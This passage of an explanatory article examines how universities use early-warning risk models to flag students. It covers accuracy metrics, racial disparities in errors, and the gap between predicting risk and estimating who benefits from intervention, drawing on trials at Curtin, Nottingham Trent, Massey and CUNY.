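# Acting on early-warning predictions in higher education: what risk models and intervention studies can show

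## Early-warning systems and the two questions they raise

An early-warning system in higher education is a model or rule that flags students likely to fail a course or leave, early enough for staff to act. It uses data that universities already hold, namely grades, attendance registers, library loans, and logs from the learning management system (LMS). The LMS is the online platform that holds course materials and submissions and records students' activity. In Britain it is usually called a virtual learning environment. TASO's *Learning analytics* (2023), a project page from the British Centre for Transforming Access and Student Outcomes in Higher Education, describes the usual practice. A university collates engagement data, identifies students with little or no engagement, and emails them or offers them a support call. An intervention is whatever staff do in response to a flag.

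Purdue University in Indiana piloted one of the earliest systems, Course Signals, in 2007. *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (Dutta, 2026) reports that it combined grades, academic history, demographic characteristics and LMS activity into a red, yellow or green light on the student's course page, and that instructors followed up. Georgia State University in Atlanta launched a larger system in 2012. It checks more than 40,000 undergraduates every day against roughly 800 risk factors and alerts their advisers.

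Such systems are now common, at least in the United States. In spring 2026 the trade publication Inside Higher Ed and the firm Hanover Research surveyed the technology chiefs of American colleges. Flaherty and Custer (2026), in *2026 Survey of Campus Chief Technology/Information Officers*, report that 72 per cent said their institution uses early-alert and intervention systems and 54 per cent said it uses predictive analytics to identify at-risk students early. Seventeen per cent said their institution does not use predictive analytics for student success. Only 130 of the 2,379 people invited took part, so these figures are a rough guide. Since April 2024, Australia has required universities to identify students at risk of failing.

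### One flag from start to finish

TASO's *Final analysis report* (2023) describes an early-warning system at Nottingham Trent University in England. A dashboard gathers seven kinds of daily data: logins to the LMS, visits to its learning rooms, attendance, online submissions, use of online resources, entry to buildings and library loans. It generates an alert if a first-year student has no recorded activity in any of the seven for 10 consecutive days of term. For students in later years, the threshold is 14 days.

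The dashboard then emails the student's personal tutor to say that a support call will follow in two days. The tutor can stop the call if, for example, the student is on a study break. The next morning, the student gets an email announcing a call within 24 hours and can decline the call. A member of a central support team tries up to twice to hold a coaching-style conversation and logs the result, such as speaking to the student or leaving a voicemail. Meanwhile, the dashboard keeps recording whether the student returns to class or to the LMS.

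Between 11 October and 14 December 2022 the system flagged 2,207 of 26,667 undergraduates, about 8 per cent. The university assigned roughly half of them to an automatic call and sent the others an email inviting them to request one. Of those due an automatic call, 41 per cent answered. In the ten days after the flag, students in both groups attended about one timetabled session in seven, and 41 per cent triggered another alert later that term. These figures cannot show whether the contact helped, because every flagged student was due either a call or an email, so there was no comparison group without contact.

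### Simple rules and trained models

Nottingham Trent's alert is a simple rule, in which a computer compares a count with a fixed number, and Curtin University in Perth, Australia, has another. Since 2021, staff in Curtin's business faculty have flagged first-year commerce students who click on a unit's LMS page fewer than 15 times in the first three weeks of semester (a unit is a single course). *Post-trial review report* (Ho, Carson and colleagues, 2026) gives the reasons for both numbers. Staff had noticed that students with fewer than 15 clicks were more likely to fail their first assessment in Weeks 4 and 5, and that this group went on to fail later work or not attempt it. They count clicks for only three weeks because the census date, the last day on which a student can drop a unit without paying for it, is at the end of Week 4.

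In 2024 the team had difficulty extending the rule to second- and third-year students. Their first threshold, 10 clicks by the end of Week 2, flagged too few students for the planned trial and did not strongly predict who would pass. Ho and colleagues point out that older students often turn to the online materials later in the semester. The team went back to 15 clicks in three weeks and also flagged students with an earlier failed unit, a repeat enrolment, or conditional academic status. These criteria flagged 901 of 1,800 students, about half the cohort.

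Missing or failing an assignment was also meant to trigger a flag, but the data arrived too late. Of 313 assessment items, only 57 had final marks by Week 10, the last week in which students could withdraw. Some students had already handed in their work by the time they were told it was missing, and errors in the university's records caused false flags. In the first semester, many students objected to the label "academically at-risk", and staff later rewrote their messages in more positive language.

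A trained model replaces the single count with a formula that a computer fits to data on past students. *Lost in Translation* (2022), a study based on interviews with 15 education researchers, describes the standard method for predicting dropout. The developer takes several years of records containing inputs, such as grades, attendance and demographic information, and whether each student dropped out, which is the target. The computer then searches for the function of the inputs that best predicts the target, both for those records and for new students. For a current student, the function returns a risk score, which is the estimated probability of a bad outcome given the information available on a stated date.

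Massey University in New Zealand uses a model of this kind, described in *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (Susnjak, Bakhshov and Mathrani, 2025). The developers trained it on 250,000 student records, and every day it recalculates the probability that each student will complete their qualification. The degree programme, recent failures and withdrawals, study load and past grades affect this score most, but daily activity such as pages viewed and quizzes taken also affects it. Support staff, rather than the model, decide whom to email, phone or text, and they use the score as one of their main inputs.

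Anyone can check a rule like Curtin's by counting clicks, but it only divides students into two groups. A model can rank all students and combine many signals, but it needs a long history of data to learn from. Without that history, a simple rule can work better. EDUCAUSE Review's *Weathering the Storm* reports that the at-risk model at Charles Sturt University in Australia was inaccurate for new students, for whom the university had little learning data, while a missed early assignment accurately identified disengaged students.

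Some newer tools are meant to contact students without waiting for staff. *5 Ways AI Is Reshaping Student Success* (Bay, 2026) reports that Austin Community College in Texas was rolling out the first version of an AI platform to about 46,000 students in autumn 2026. The college's chancellor, Russell Lowery-Hart, described the goal as "The grade goes in, the student gets notified", after which the student can immediately book tutoring online or at the nearest centre. Dutta expects later systems to choose interventions and learn from the results, with people involved in the consequential decisions. Such automation could prevent some of the delays that Curtin ran into. It could also remove the chance for a tutor to call off a pointless phone call, as tutors at Nottingham Trent can, and sending messages sooner may not make them helpful.

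### Who is at risk, and who benefits

A university that acts on early-warning flags needs to answer two questions: which students are likely to do badly, and which will do better because of the intervention. Dutta argues that higher education has confused the two. A model can predict departures very accurately and still give staff no guidance, since the best predictors, such as earlier grades, are often things the university can no longer change. *Early Academic Capital as the Causal Origin of Dropout* (2026) reports that, in an engineering curriculum, the variables most strongly associated with dropout were not the ones whose change would reduce it most efficiently. That result comes from a causal model of past records, not an experiment, so it is suggestive at best.

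Research has concentrated on prediction. *Lost in Translation*, which drew on interviews about machine-learning papers in education, found that these papers often left out what happens after the prediction, including who sees the dropout scores. TASO's *Using learning analytics to prompt student support interventions* found little causal evidence on the effect of acting on a flag, and almost none from Britain, so TASO commissioned trials at Nottingham Trent University and Sheffield Hallam University.

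Statisticians make the question about benefit precise by defining two potential outcomes for each student. For one student in one course, a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. Y(1) is the result if the university intervenes, and Y(0), the baseline outcome, is the result if it does not. The treatment effect, Y(1) − Y(0), is +1 if the intervention turns a fail into a pass, 0 if it does not change the result, and −1 if it turns a pass into a fail.

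The student either gets the phone call or does not, so the university sees only Y(1) or Y(0) and cannot calculate the difference for any one person. *Uplift Regression* (2019), a paper on software for deciding whom to target, credits the formal framework to Rubin in 1974 and cites Holland's 1986 work for the term "fundamental problem of causal inference". Richer data on the student does not solve this problem, because the missing outcome never happened. Researchers can instead hope to estimate the average difference over many students, some of whom got the intervention and some of whom did not.

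In this notation the ideal risk score for students with characteristics x is

r(x) = P(Y(0) = 0 | x),

the probability that such a student fails without the intervention. (A model trained on students who had already received some help estimates their risk with that help included.) The conditional effect is the average treatment effect among students who share those characteristics:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x].

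Y(1) appears only in the second formula, so a university that knew r(x) perfectly would still know only the upper limit of the benefit, τ(x). An intervention can add passes only among students who would otherwise fail, so τ(x) cannot exceed r(x). Among students with a 10 per cent risk of failing, an intervention can raise the pass rate by at most 10 percentage points. Among students with a 90 per cent risk, it could raise the rate by as much as 90 points or not at all.

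Four imagined students show how far the answers to the two questions can differ. The early-warning system has flagged all four. Ana rarely logs in because she works from the textbook, and she will pass whatever the university does. Ben has missed a deadline, does not know that he can ask for an extension, and will pass only if someone tells him. Chloe works full-time night shifts and will fail with or without a phone call. Dev is behind but would recover without a call. If he gets one, he will take it as proof that he does not belong at university and give up.

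| Student | Risk score | Without contact, Y(0) | With contact, Y(1) | Effect, Y(1) − Y(0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe | 0.90 | Fail (0) | Fail (0) | 0 |
| Dev | 0.70 | Pass (1) | Fail (0) | −1 |
| Ben | 0.60 | Fail (0) | Pass (1) | +1 |
| Ana | 0.55 | Pass (1) | Pass (1) | 0 |

If nobody calls, Ana and Dev pass. An adviser who has time for two calls and starts at the top of the risk list phones Chloe and Dev, and then only Ana passes. Calling only Ben would lead to three passes. Calling all four leads to two, the same number as calling nobody, so the average effect is zero even though the call helped Ben and harmed Dev. After calling all four, the adviser would know only that Ana and Ben passed and that Chloe and Dev failed, and couldn't tell which of the two who passed had needed the call.

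With different invented scores, Ben could have been at the top of the list, and the adviser would have been right to follow it. Whether benefit rises with risk is an empirical question, and the answer can differ between interventions and groups of students.

Students like Ana, who would pass without extra help, seem to be common. In Curtin's trial with second- and third-year students, Ho and colleagues report a pass rate of 89 per cent among flagged students who received no special contact. The figure excludes students who withdrew, and the group could still use the university's ordinary support services, but most of those who stayed did not need the extra intervention to pass. Dev's case has a parallel in commerce. *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025) describes a subscription retailer whose customers with very low retention scores, the ones most likely to leave, responded negatively to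 messages meant to keep them, possibly because they found the messages intrusive. This shows that contact can backfire among the people a risk list puts first, though students may not respond as shoppers do.

In 2024, Curtin University randomly assigned first-year students either to its support scheme or to a comparison group that could still use other services. The scheme classed students with low LMS activity as medium risk and sent them emails and texts. It classed those with the least activity, or none, as high risk and gave them phone support as well. According to the Australian Centre for Student Equity and Success' *The impact of academically at-risk student management practices*, the scheme led more medium-risk students to withdraw from a unit before the census date, but not more high-risk students, who received more intensive support. It did not significantly improve engagement,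 assignment completion or grades. Because the two risk groups received different kinds of contact, the trial cannot show whether risk level explains the difference in withdrawals. The centre counts the early withdrawals as a benefit because the students avoided fees for units they were at risk of failing, but a university that judged its outreach by unit completions would have to count them as a loss.

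## What tests of predictive accuracy show

Researchers usually test an early-warning model on past students. They fit the model to one set of records, use it to score a separate set, and compare the scores with what happened to those students. For example, in *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, Bird, Castleman and Song (2023) fitted a model of course completion to 4.4 million course enrolments at Virginia's community colleges from 2014 to 2018, then tested it on 754,209 enrolments from 2019. Testing on a later year resembles real use, because a university applies its model to students who arrive after those in the training data.

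### Recall, precision, AUC and calibration

Suppose 200 of 1,000 students will leave if nobody intervenes, and a model flags some of the 1,000. Recall is the share of leavers the model flags. The false-positive rate is the share of stayers it flags. Precision is the share of flagged students who are leavers.

With a recall of 75 per cent and a false-positive rate of 20 per cent, the model flags 150 of the 200 leavers and misses the other 50. It also flags 160 of the 800 stayers, so 150 of its 310 flags are correct, a precision of 48 per cent.

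Precision depends on how common leaving is. If b is the share of students who will leave,

precision = (recall × b) / (recall × b + false-positive rate × (1 − b)).

At a university where only 40 of 1,000 students will leave, the same recall and false-positive rate produce 30 correct flags and 192 false ones, so precision drops to 14 per cent. A university with few leavers may therefore get more false alarms per correct flag than a test elsewhere showed.

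Accuracy, in the narrow sense, is the share of predictions that are right. The model in the example correctly classifies 150 leavers and 640 stayers, so its accuracy is 79 per cent. Predicting that nobody will leave would be 80 per cent accurate but identify no one to help.

Recall and the false-positive rate both rise when staff lower the threshold for a flag. AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold, does not depend on which threshold staff choose. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen leaver has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen stayer. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every leaver has a higher score than every stayer.

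Calibration concerns the size of the scores. In a calibrated model,

P(leaves | risk score = s) = s,

so 30 per cent of the students with a score of 0.30 leave. Halving every score would not change the order of the students, and AUC would stay the same, but the model would then understate everyone's risk by half. A university that wants to forecast how many students will leave needs calibration, while one that only wants to sort students by risk can manage without it.

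### When staff can call only 100 students

Few support teams can call all 310 flagged students. If the team in the example has time for 100 calls, the number of at-risk students it reaches depends on how well the model ranks students near the top of the list. Recall and precision at the original threshold do not measure that ranking.

| Whom staff call | Calls | Leavers called | Stayers called | Share of all leavers |
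|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone flagged | 310 | 150 | 160 | 75% |
| 100 students at random | 100 | 20 | 80 | 10% |
| 100 flagged students at random | 100 | 48 | 52 | 24% |
| The 100 highest scores, if 70 are leavers | 100 | 70 | 30 | 35% |
| The 100 highest scores, if the ranking is perfect | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50% |

The numbers for random choices are averages, the 70 leavers in the fourth row are an assumption, and none of the figures includes the effect of a call. Even with a perfect model, this team can reach at most half the leavers, because it can make only 100 calls and there are 200 leavers. For such a team, the most informative test result is the precision among the 100 highest scores. AUC is a poor substitute because it also depends on how well the model ranks students too far down the list to be called.

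### Which outcome counts as positive

For Massey University's model, Susnjak and colleagues report an AUC of 0.891, a precision of 0.829, a recall of 0.942 and an accuracy of 0.824 on records outside the training data. The "positive" class, the outcome whose precision and recall they report, is almost certainly completing a qualification rather than failing to complete one. If so, the recall is the share of completers the model correctly identified, and it does not support their conclusion that the model detects at-risk students with high sensitivity (another word for recall).

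The model outputs a probability of success, and tests of an earlier version treated completion as the positive class. That version used 14,918 yearly records, 72 per cent of them from students who completed. For comparison, its developer tested a rule that predicts the most common outcome, completion, for every student. The rule had a recall of 100 per cent and a precision of 71.9 per cent. Those scores are possible only if completion is the positive class, because the rule never predicts non-completion and would otherwise have a recall of zero.

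The later figures fit the same reading. Let p be the share of records in the positive class. The model misses 0.058p of them, and a precision of 0.829 implies false positives equal to 0.194p. Together these errors must make up the 17.6 per cent of predictions that are wrong, so p is about 0.70, close to the completion rate in the earlier data. For 1,000 records, the predictions would look roughly like this:

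| | Predicted to complete | Predicted not to complete |
|---|---|---|
| Completed (698) | 657 | 41 |
| Did not complete (302) | 135 | 167 |

The counts are approximate. The reported F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall, is 0.871, whereas the other figures imply 0.88.

On this reading, the model correctly identifies 94 per cent of the students who complete but only about 55 per cent of those who do not. If staff contacted everyone predicted not to complete, they would miss 135 of the 302 non-completers, though about 80 per cent of the students they contacted would be correctly identified. The model's 82 per cent accuracy is also less impressive given that predicting completion for everyone would be 70 per cent accurate.

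The model may still be useful. Its AUC of 0.891 indicates that it ranks students well, and this figure is the same whichever outcome counts as positive. Massey's staff could identify more non-completers by also contacting students with a higher predicted chance of success, but this would produce more false alarms.

### Accuracy and the time left to help

A late prediction can draw on more data about marks and activity, but it leaves less time to act. *When Administrative Networks Fail* (Paz, 2025) reports one of the highest accuracies in recent work, an AUC of 0.978 for dropout among 1,343 civil engineering students at a public university in Argentina. The model uses data available by the end of the third semester, including early grades, failures in key courses and the number of courses passed. By then a struggling student has spent a year and a half on the degree. The sample also included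 only students with complete enrolment records for all three semesters, so the result doesn't show how accurate predictions would be in the first weeks, when many universities want to flag students.

Paz's first results were even better, with an AUC of exactly 1.00. That was implausible, and a check found two administrative variables that the university recorded after the outcome, a problem known as data leakage. A field such as final enrolment status can predict dropout perfectly in old records, but it can't help predict a current student's outcome because it doesn't exist yet. After removing both variables, Paz tested whether adding data on which students took courses and exams together would help, but this slightly lowered the AUC, from 0.9776 to 0.9768.

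Saqr, López-Pernas and colleagues (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out*, looked for warning signs in each student's own pattern of work, using the idea of critical slowing down from research on ecosystems and the climate. As a system nears collapse, it recovers more slowly from small shocks, so its fluctuations grow and each value becomes more like the one before. The team measured both effects, along with related statistics, in 1.67 million practice attempts by 9,401 users of a digital mathematics platform. Warning signals appeared in 88.2 per cent of students before they stopped practising, mostly late in their activity.

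The 88.2 per cent figure is a form of recall, so judging an alert based on these signals would also require the false-positive rate among students who carry on. Stopping practice on a maths platform is also different from leaving a university. If most warnings come late, staff may have less time to act than the paper's title suggests.

Within a single course, the useful data often arrive with the first marks. *Which CS1 Students Will Fail?* (2026), a study of 284 computing students, proposes a dashboard that would calculate its main predictor after the first test. This works only if the first test is early and staff mark it quickly. Most marks came too late at Curtin University, where Ho and colleagues also found that 22 of 108 units assessed students in small steps over several weeks, with results available only at the end of semester.

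To decide when to flag students, a university would need to test the same model at several points in term, each time using only the data available on that date. It would then compare the model's precision at each date when it flags only as many students as staff can contact, and consider which options those students still have. A moderately precise prediction in Week 3 may be more useful than a very precise one in Week 11, when students have fewer options.

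### A valid rule can fail in another group

Curtin's click rule worked well enough for first-year students. When staff extended the scheme to second- and third-year students, Ho and colleagues analysed past records of students in those year groups and found that low early activity "did not reliably predict student outcomes". They got this result only after the trial had begun. A central university team uses a similar sign, no LMS activity by Week 2, which also has not been validated for later-year students.

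The click rule probably failed because older students tend to open the materials later. Late enrollment can also make early click counts misleading, because a student who joins in Week 3 has had little time to click on anything.

The wider criteria that Curtin then adopted picked out students at higher risk. Flagged students who received no special contact had a failure rate of 11 per cent, compared with a faculty average of about 6 per cent. But this precision of 11 per cent means that about eight of every nine flags for failure were false alarms. Precision would be higher if withdrawals also counted as a bad outcome.

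Trained models can also predict less well outside the setting they were built for. Saqr and colleagues observe that many models predict well within one course, but that differences in course design and students have made the results hard to replicate elsewhere. *Which CS1 Students Will Fail?* lists validation on new cohorts and other courses as future work, and its training data end with the 2020/21 cohort. A university that buys or borrows a model should therefore test it on its own recent students, separately for each group it plans to flag.

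### Errors that differ between student groups

An overall accuracy figure can also hide large differences within one university system. In *Inside the Black Box*, Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2023) examined models that predict whether American students at four-year colleges will earn a bachelor's degree. They used a national survey of people who were in tenth grade in 2002, with 27 predictors such as school grades, family background and demographic traits. They fitted four common types of model to 80 per cent of the students, tested them on the rest, and repeated this for 30 random splits. On average, the models were right 77 per cent of the time.

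The errors followed a pattern by race. The table gives the results for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees.

| Group | Earned a degree | Predicted to earn one | Graduates predicted to fail | Non-graduates predicted to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 73% | 89% | 6% | 73% |
| White | 72% | 84% | 12% | 65% |
| Hispanic | 63% | 61% | 21% | 28% |
| Black | 56% | 60% | 19% | 33% |

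Black and Hispanic students who went on to graduate were more likely than White graduates to be predicted to fail, and White and Asian students who did not graduate were far more likely to be predicted to succeed. If a college used the predictions for admissions, these errors would disadvantage Black and Hispanic applicants. If it used them to offer tutoring, it would miss 65 per cent of the White students who needed help and 28 per cent of the Hispanic ones. The American Educational Research Association's summary, *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased*, likewise notes that biased models may bring disadvantaged students more support. Students wrongly predicted to fail would benefit only if that support is useful.

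Gándara and colleagues tried four technical corrections, but none removed the disparities. The most effective built a fairness constraint into the model's training. Another gave more weight in training to successful students from disadvantaged groups and had little effect.

Bird and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in Virginia. Among students with the same low score for predicted success, Black students succeeded less often than White students. The models understated the Black students' risk, so a college that helped students in order of predicted risk would help some White students before Black students at higher risk. In the model for degree completion, this bias was nearly four times as large when the college targeted the riskiest tenth of students as when it targeted the riskiest half.

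Both patterns can occur in the same data because Gándara and colleagues compare students with the same outcome, while Bird and colleagues compare students with the same score. For example, a model might give every student in two groups of 1,000 a risk of leaving of either 0.2 or 0.6, and flag those at 0.6. In Group A, 200 students score 0.6 and 110 of them (55 per cent) leave. In Group B, 500 students score 0.6 and 325 of them (65 per cent) leave, so the model understates the risk for Group B's flagged students.

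Now suppose that 144 of the 800 low-scoring students in Group A leave, and 110 of the 500 in Group B. Among the students who stay, the model flagged 90 of 746 in Group A, or 12 per cent, and 175 of 565 in Group B, or 31 per cent. By this measure, the false-positive rate, the model is too pessimistic about Group B. Bird and colleagues confirm that their own models would also appear to overestimate Black students' risk if they judged them by false-positive rates. Their comparison of students with equal scores is more relevant to deciding whom to help next, because staff can see only the score when they choose.

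In the Virginia study, having too few Black students in the training data explained little of the bias. Short academic histories did contribute, and the bias among first-time students was more than double that among returning students. Adding race to the course model reduced bias with no meaningful loss of performance, but adding it to the degree model had the opposite effect. The results differed even with the same colleges and data source, so a correction that works for one prediction needs testing before anyone applies it to another.

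### When past help changes the data

Every test described so far compares predictions with recorded outcomes. Once staff act on flags, those outcomes include the effect of their help. Suppose staff contact a share c(x) of the students with characteristics x, and choose them at random within that group. The rate of bad outcomes in the records is then

r(x) − c(x)τ(x),

where r(x) is the risk without the intervention and τ(x) is the average effect of the contact. A model that someone retrains on these records estimates this mixture. If the help works, it will rate the students who usually get help as safer than they would be without it.

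A hypothetical university has 100 students who missed an early deadline and another 100 who failed a unit last year. Without calls, 60 students in the first group and 40 in the second would leave. Calling everyone in the deadline group would prevent 30 departures, and calling everyone in the failed-unit group would prevent 10. Staff can call 100 students a year, and similar students arrive each year.

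| Year | Whom staff call | Missed deadline: leavers | Failed unit: leavers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| 2 | Missed deadline | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| 3 | Failed unit | 60 | 30 | 90 |

After Year 1, the model gives students in the deadline group a risk of 0.60, and staff rightly call them in Year 2. Thirty fewer students leave. But precision among the students called drops from 60 to 30 per cent, and the model's AUC across all 200 students drops from 0.60 to about 0.45, which is worse than chance. Someone who saw only these accuracy figures would think the model had stopped working.

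After retraining on Year 2 data, the model gives the deadline group a score of 0.30 and the failed-unit group 0.40. Staff therefore switch their calls to the failed-unit group in Year 3, and total departures rise to 90. Retraining on Year 3 data would lead staff to switch back to the deadline group.

The size of this problem depends on how often staff intervene and how well the interventions work. Susnjak and colleagues count 212 recorded interventions at Massey in 2022, 848 in 2023 and 1,486 in 2024. These are few compared with the 250,000 training records, but they are concentrated among students whom staff consider at risk, for whom the score matters most. If the interventions reduce course failures, as the team's evaluation estimates, a model retrained on the later years could underestimate how much similar students need support.

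Helping some groups of students more than others can also distort comparisons between them. Bird and colleagues mention a related problem, selective labels, in which human decisions affect the outcome a model learns to predict. If advisers call one group more often and the calls work, that group will look less risky in the next version of the model.

Accuracy can also fall for ordinary reasons, such as a new curriculum or a fault in the data feed, and outcomes alone are not enough to distinguish these causes from successful help. Training a model only on records from before outreach began keeps the effects of outreach out of the data, but those records become outdated. Adding past contact as an input may not fully account for those effects, because advisers may choose whom to contact for reasons not recorded in the data.

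The cleanest way to check predictions is to withhold the extra contact from a random sample of flagged students and compare their outcomes with their scores. Curtin's trial did this, so its 11 per cent failure rate is a usable estimate of risk under ordinary support. But other parts of the university and individual teachers still contacted some of the students, and Ho and colleagues could not track how often.

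## When a risk score is enough to decide whom to help

Suppose a university's risk scores give the exact value of r(x), the chance of failing without help, for every student on its list. Whether it can use those scores alone to decide whom to help depends on what it knows about the help.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare two decisions about rain. Someone who sees clouds must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Umbrellas don't affect the weather, and everyone knows what they do in the rain, so a forecast is all this person needs. A policymaker facing a drought must decide whether to pay for a rain dance. A forecast is not enough for that decision, because the policymaker also needs to know whether dancing causes rain.

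The difference can be written as a formula. Let a be the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff, which depends on both. The payoff from doing slightly more of the action is

dπ/da = ∂π/∂a + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂a).

The first term is the direct payoff. For an umbrella, this depends on whether it rains, so estimating it requires a prediction of Y. The second term is the payoff from changing the outcome, which requires an estimate of the action's causal effect, ∂Y/∂a. This term is zero for an umbrella because carrying one doesn't affect the rain, and decisions like this are called prediction policy problems. A rain dance has no direct payoff, so its value depends only on the second term.

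Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. They fitted a mortality model to two-thirds of the records of 98,090 older Americans who had the operation in 2010, and tested it on the rest. Overall, 4.2 per cent of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, compared with 24 per cent of the tenth with the highest predicted risk. In a simulation, giving that tenth's operations to eligible patients at ordinary risk avoided 10,512 futile operations a year.

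Predicting the risk of death is enough to decide who should get a joint replacement, because doctors already know how the operation helps patients who survive. The patients at highest risk come last, since the benefit falls as the risk of death rises. So even when prediction is enough to make the decision, high risk is not automatically a reason to act.

For some university decisions, as with carrying an umbrella, a good forecast is enough. The number of rooms a university books for resit exams does not change how many students fail, so it only needs to predict that number. A phone call to a flagged student is closer to a rain dance, because almost all its value lies in changing what happens to the student. Kleinberg and colleagues nevertheless list finding the highest-risk young people for interventions as a prediction problem. That is right only if someone has already shown that the intervention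 works and that it helps the highest-risk people most.

For some kinds of help, a risk score may be nearly enough. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) discusses a project in Los Angeles that predicts who will become homeless so that outreach workers can offer them cash. If the cash is enough to prevent homelessness for nearly everyone, differences in how people respond hardly matter and prediction is sufficient. A university might be in this position with students whose only obstacle to re-enrolling is a small unpaid bill that it can cancel.

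### The decision rule

Let v be the value the university puts on one more student passing, and c the cost of helping one student. It should help a student with characteristics x if

τ(x) × v > c,

where τ(x) is the conditional effect, the average gain among students like this one. If a pass is worth £2,000 and a call costs £10 of staff time, the call is worth making when it raises the chance of passing by more than half a percentage point. These prices are invented. Risk does not appear in the rule, so a student with a 10 per cent risk can qualify when one with a 90 per cent risk does not. If staff can't reach everyone who qualifies, and v and c are the same for all, they should start with the largest τ(x).

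Most universities don't know τ(x) and start with the largest r(x) instead. To see when the two orders agree, let s(x) be the share of would-be failures that the help turns into passes, and h(x) the share of would-be passes that it turns into failures. Then

τ(x) = r(x)s(x) − (1 − r(x))h(x).

If the help never does harm, h(x) is zero and the effect is r(x)s(x). If s(x) is also the same for everyone, the effect is proportional to risk, so ranking students by risk gives the same order as ranking them by effect.

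Ranking students by risk can differ from ranking them by benefit when riskier students are harder to help. Suppose a call prevents 10 per cent of failures among students with a 30 per cent risk, lowering their failure rate by 3 percentage points. Students with a 60 per cent risk benefit more only if the call prevents over 5 per cent of their failures. If it prevents 4 per cent, their failure rate falls by 2.4 points, and ranking by risk puts the group that benefits less first.

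If a call can also cause students to fail, it may do more harm than good for those at low risk. If it rescues 10 per cent of students who would otherwise fail but causes 2 per cent of those who would otherwise pass to fail, whatever their risk, the net benefit still rises with risk. But it is negative for students whose risk is below about 17 per cent, so staff should not call them.

Ranking students by risk matches ranking them by benefit only if the effect rises with risk. Fernández-Loría and Loría (2025) point out in *The Amenability Framework* that a team with a fixed number of places can rely on a weaker condition. If staff can call 100 students, the 100 with the highest scores must also be the 100 who would gain most, but the order within that group doesn't matter.

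### Whether benefit rises with risk in practice

A person's risk can be unrelated to how much they would gain from help, as one American programme shows. States predict how long people who claim unemployment benefit will need it, and require those with the longest predicted claims to attend employment services and training. Liu, Raji and colleagues describe a 2003 evaluation by Black and others, whose model predicted the length of claims better than earlier models in other states. But predicted length was generally unrelated to how much the services helped, so even more accurate predictions would not have directed the services any better.

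Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, looked for a link between predicted risk and treatment effect in five randomised trials. The trials tested grants to very poor families in India, job training, a treatment for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches, and small kindergarten classes in Tennessee. For each trial, they used the comparison group to predict outcomes without treatment, then estimated the effect at each level of predicted risk.

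In most of the five trials, people at higher risk seemed to benefit more, but in the job training trial the estimated benefit was about the same at every level of risk. The margins of error were wide in all the trials, and there was very little statistically significant evidence that high-risk people gained more. Choosing people by risk tended to do somewhat better than choosing at random, though the margins of error overlapped in all five. This is weak support for starting with high-risk students if a university has no information about an intervention's effects. None of the five interventions resembles an email or a call to an undergraduate.

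### When help multiplies the odds

A simple example shows how the same help can produce very different gains. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a student with a 50 per cent chance has odds of 1. Suppose an intervention multiplies every student's odds by 1.35. If p is the chance of success without it, the new chance is

1.35p / (1 − p + 1.35p).

| Chance of success without help | Chance with help | Gain in points | Would-be failures rescued |
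|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.6% | 1.6 | 2% |
| 10% | 13.0% | 3.0 | 3% |
| 25% | 31.0% | 6.0 | 8% |
| 50% | 57.4% | 7.4 | 15% |
| 75% | 80.2% | 5.2 | 21% |
| 90% | 92.4% | 2.4 | 24% |

The last column assumes that the help harms nobody. The gain is greatest, at 7.5 points, for students with a 46 per cent chance of success. Students with a 90 per cent chance gain little because few of them would fail without help. Nearly all students with a 5 per cent chance would fail without help, but the intervention rescues only one in sixty. Staff who help the highest-risk students first are therefore starting with those who gain least.

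The right order therefore depends on which students are on the list. If every student has a better than 46 per cent chance of success, the gain rises with risk, so the students at highest risk should come first. Many lists may be like this, since most of Curtin's flagged later-year students passed without special contact. If the students' chances of success range from 5 to 50 per cent, the order should be reversed.

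Real interventions don't necessarily multiply every student's odds by the same amount. Intensive tutoring might help students most when they are far behind, while an email might not help those students at all.

### An experiment with reminders about financial aid

Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2024), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, compared ways of choosing students in an experiment at the City University of New York. American students must renew their application for federal financial aid every year. In 2017 and 2018 the university and the behavioural-science organisation ideas42 ran trials with more than 53,000 community college students who had not renewed by February. The comparison group received the colleges' usual emails. The others also received emails and texts about where to get help, how little time the form takes and what they might lose by not filing.

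In 2017 the organisers randomly assigned half of 25,167 students to receive the extra reminders. The reminders raised the share who filed by the June deadline from 37 to 43 per cent, or by 6.4 percentage points (standard error 0.6). In 2018, among 40,638 students, they raised it from 38 to 50 per cent, or by 12.1 points (standard error 0.7).

The outcome is whether students filed a form by a certain date, not whether they stayed enrolled. The deadline was not binding, so some students may just have filed earlier than they otherwise would have.

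To find out who responded most, Athey and colleagues used a causal forest, an algorithm that estimates τ(x) from trial data. It works roughly as follows:

1. It draws 3,000 random samples of students from the trial.
2. In each sample, it repeatedly splits the students by characteristics such as age or grades. It picks splits that make the estimated effect differ as much as possible between the resulting groups, and stops before the groups become too small.
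3. For a new student, it gives each student in the trial a weight, based on how often the two fall into the same group.
4. It takes the weighted filing rate of the students who got reminders and subtracts the weighted rate of those who did not.

The algorithm never uses a student's own result to set that student's weight, which reduces the risk that its estimates reflect chance patterns. For 2017, the estimated effects ranged from about 0 to 15 points. The team found no sign that reminders discouraged anyone from filing. Students who had dropped out responded less than those still enrolled.

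The team then estimated how many students would have filed in 2017 if the university had sent reminders to only half of them, under different rules for choosing that half. Because the trial had assigned reminders at random, they could base each estimate on the students whose actual assignment matched the rule. They built each rule on one part of the data and tested it on another. They used a model fitted to the comparison group to predict who would file without reminders.

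| Who gets reminders | Share filing by the deadline | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 36.5% | 0% |
| The half least likely to file without them | about 38.5% | under a third |
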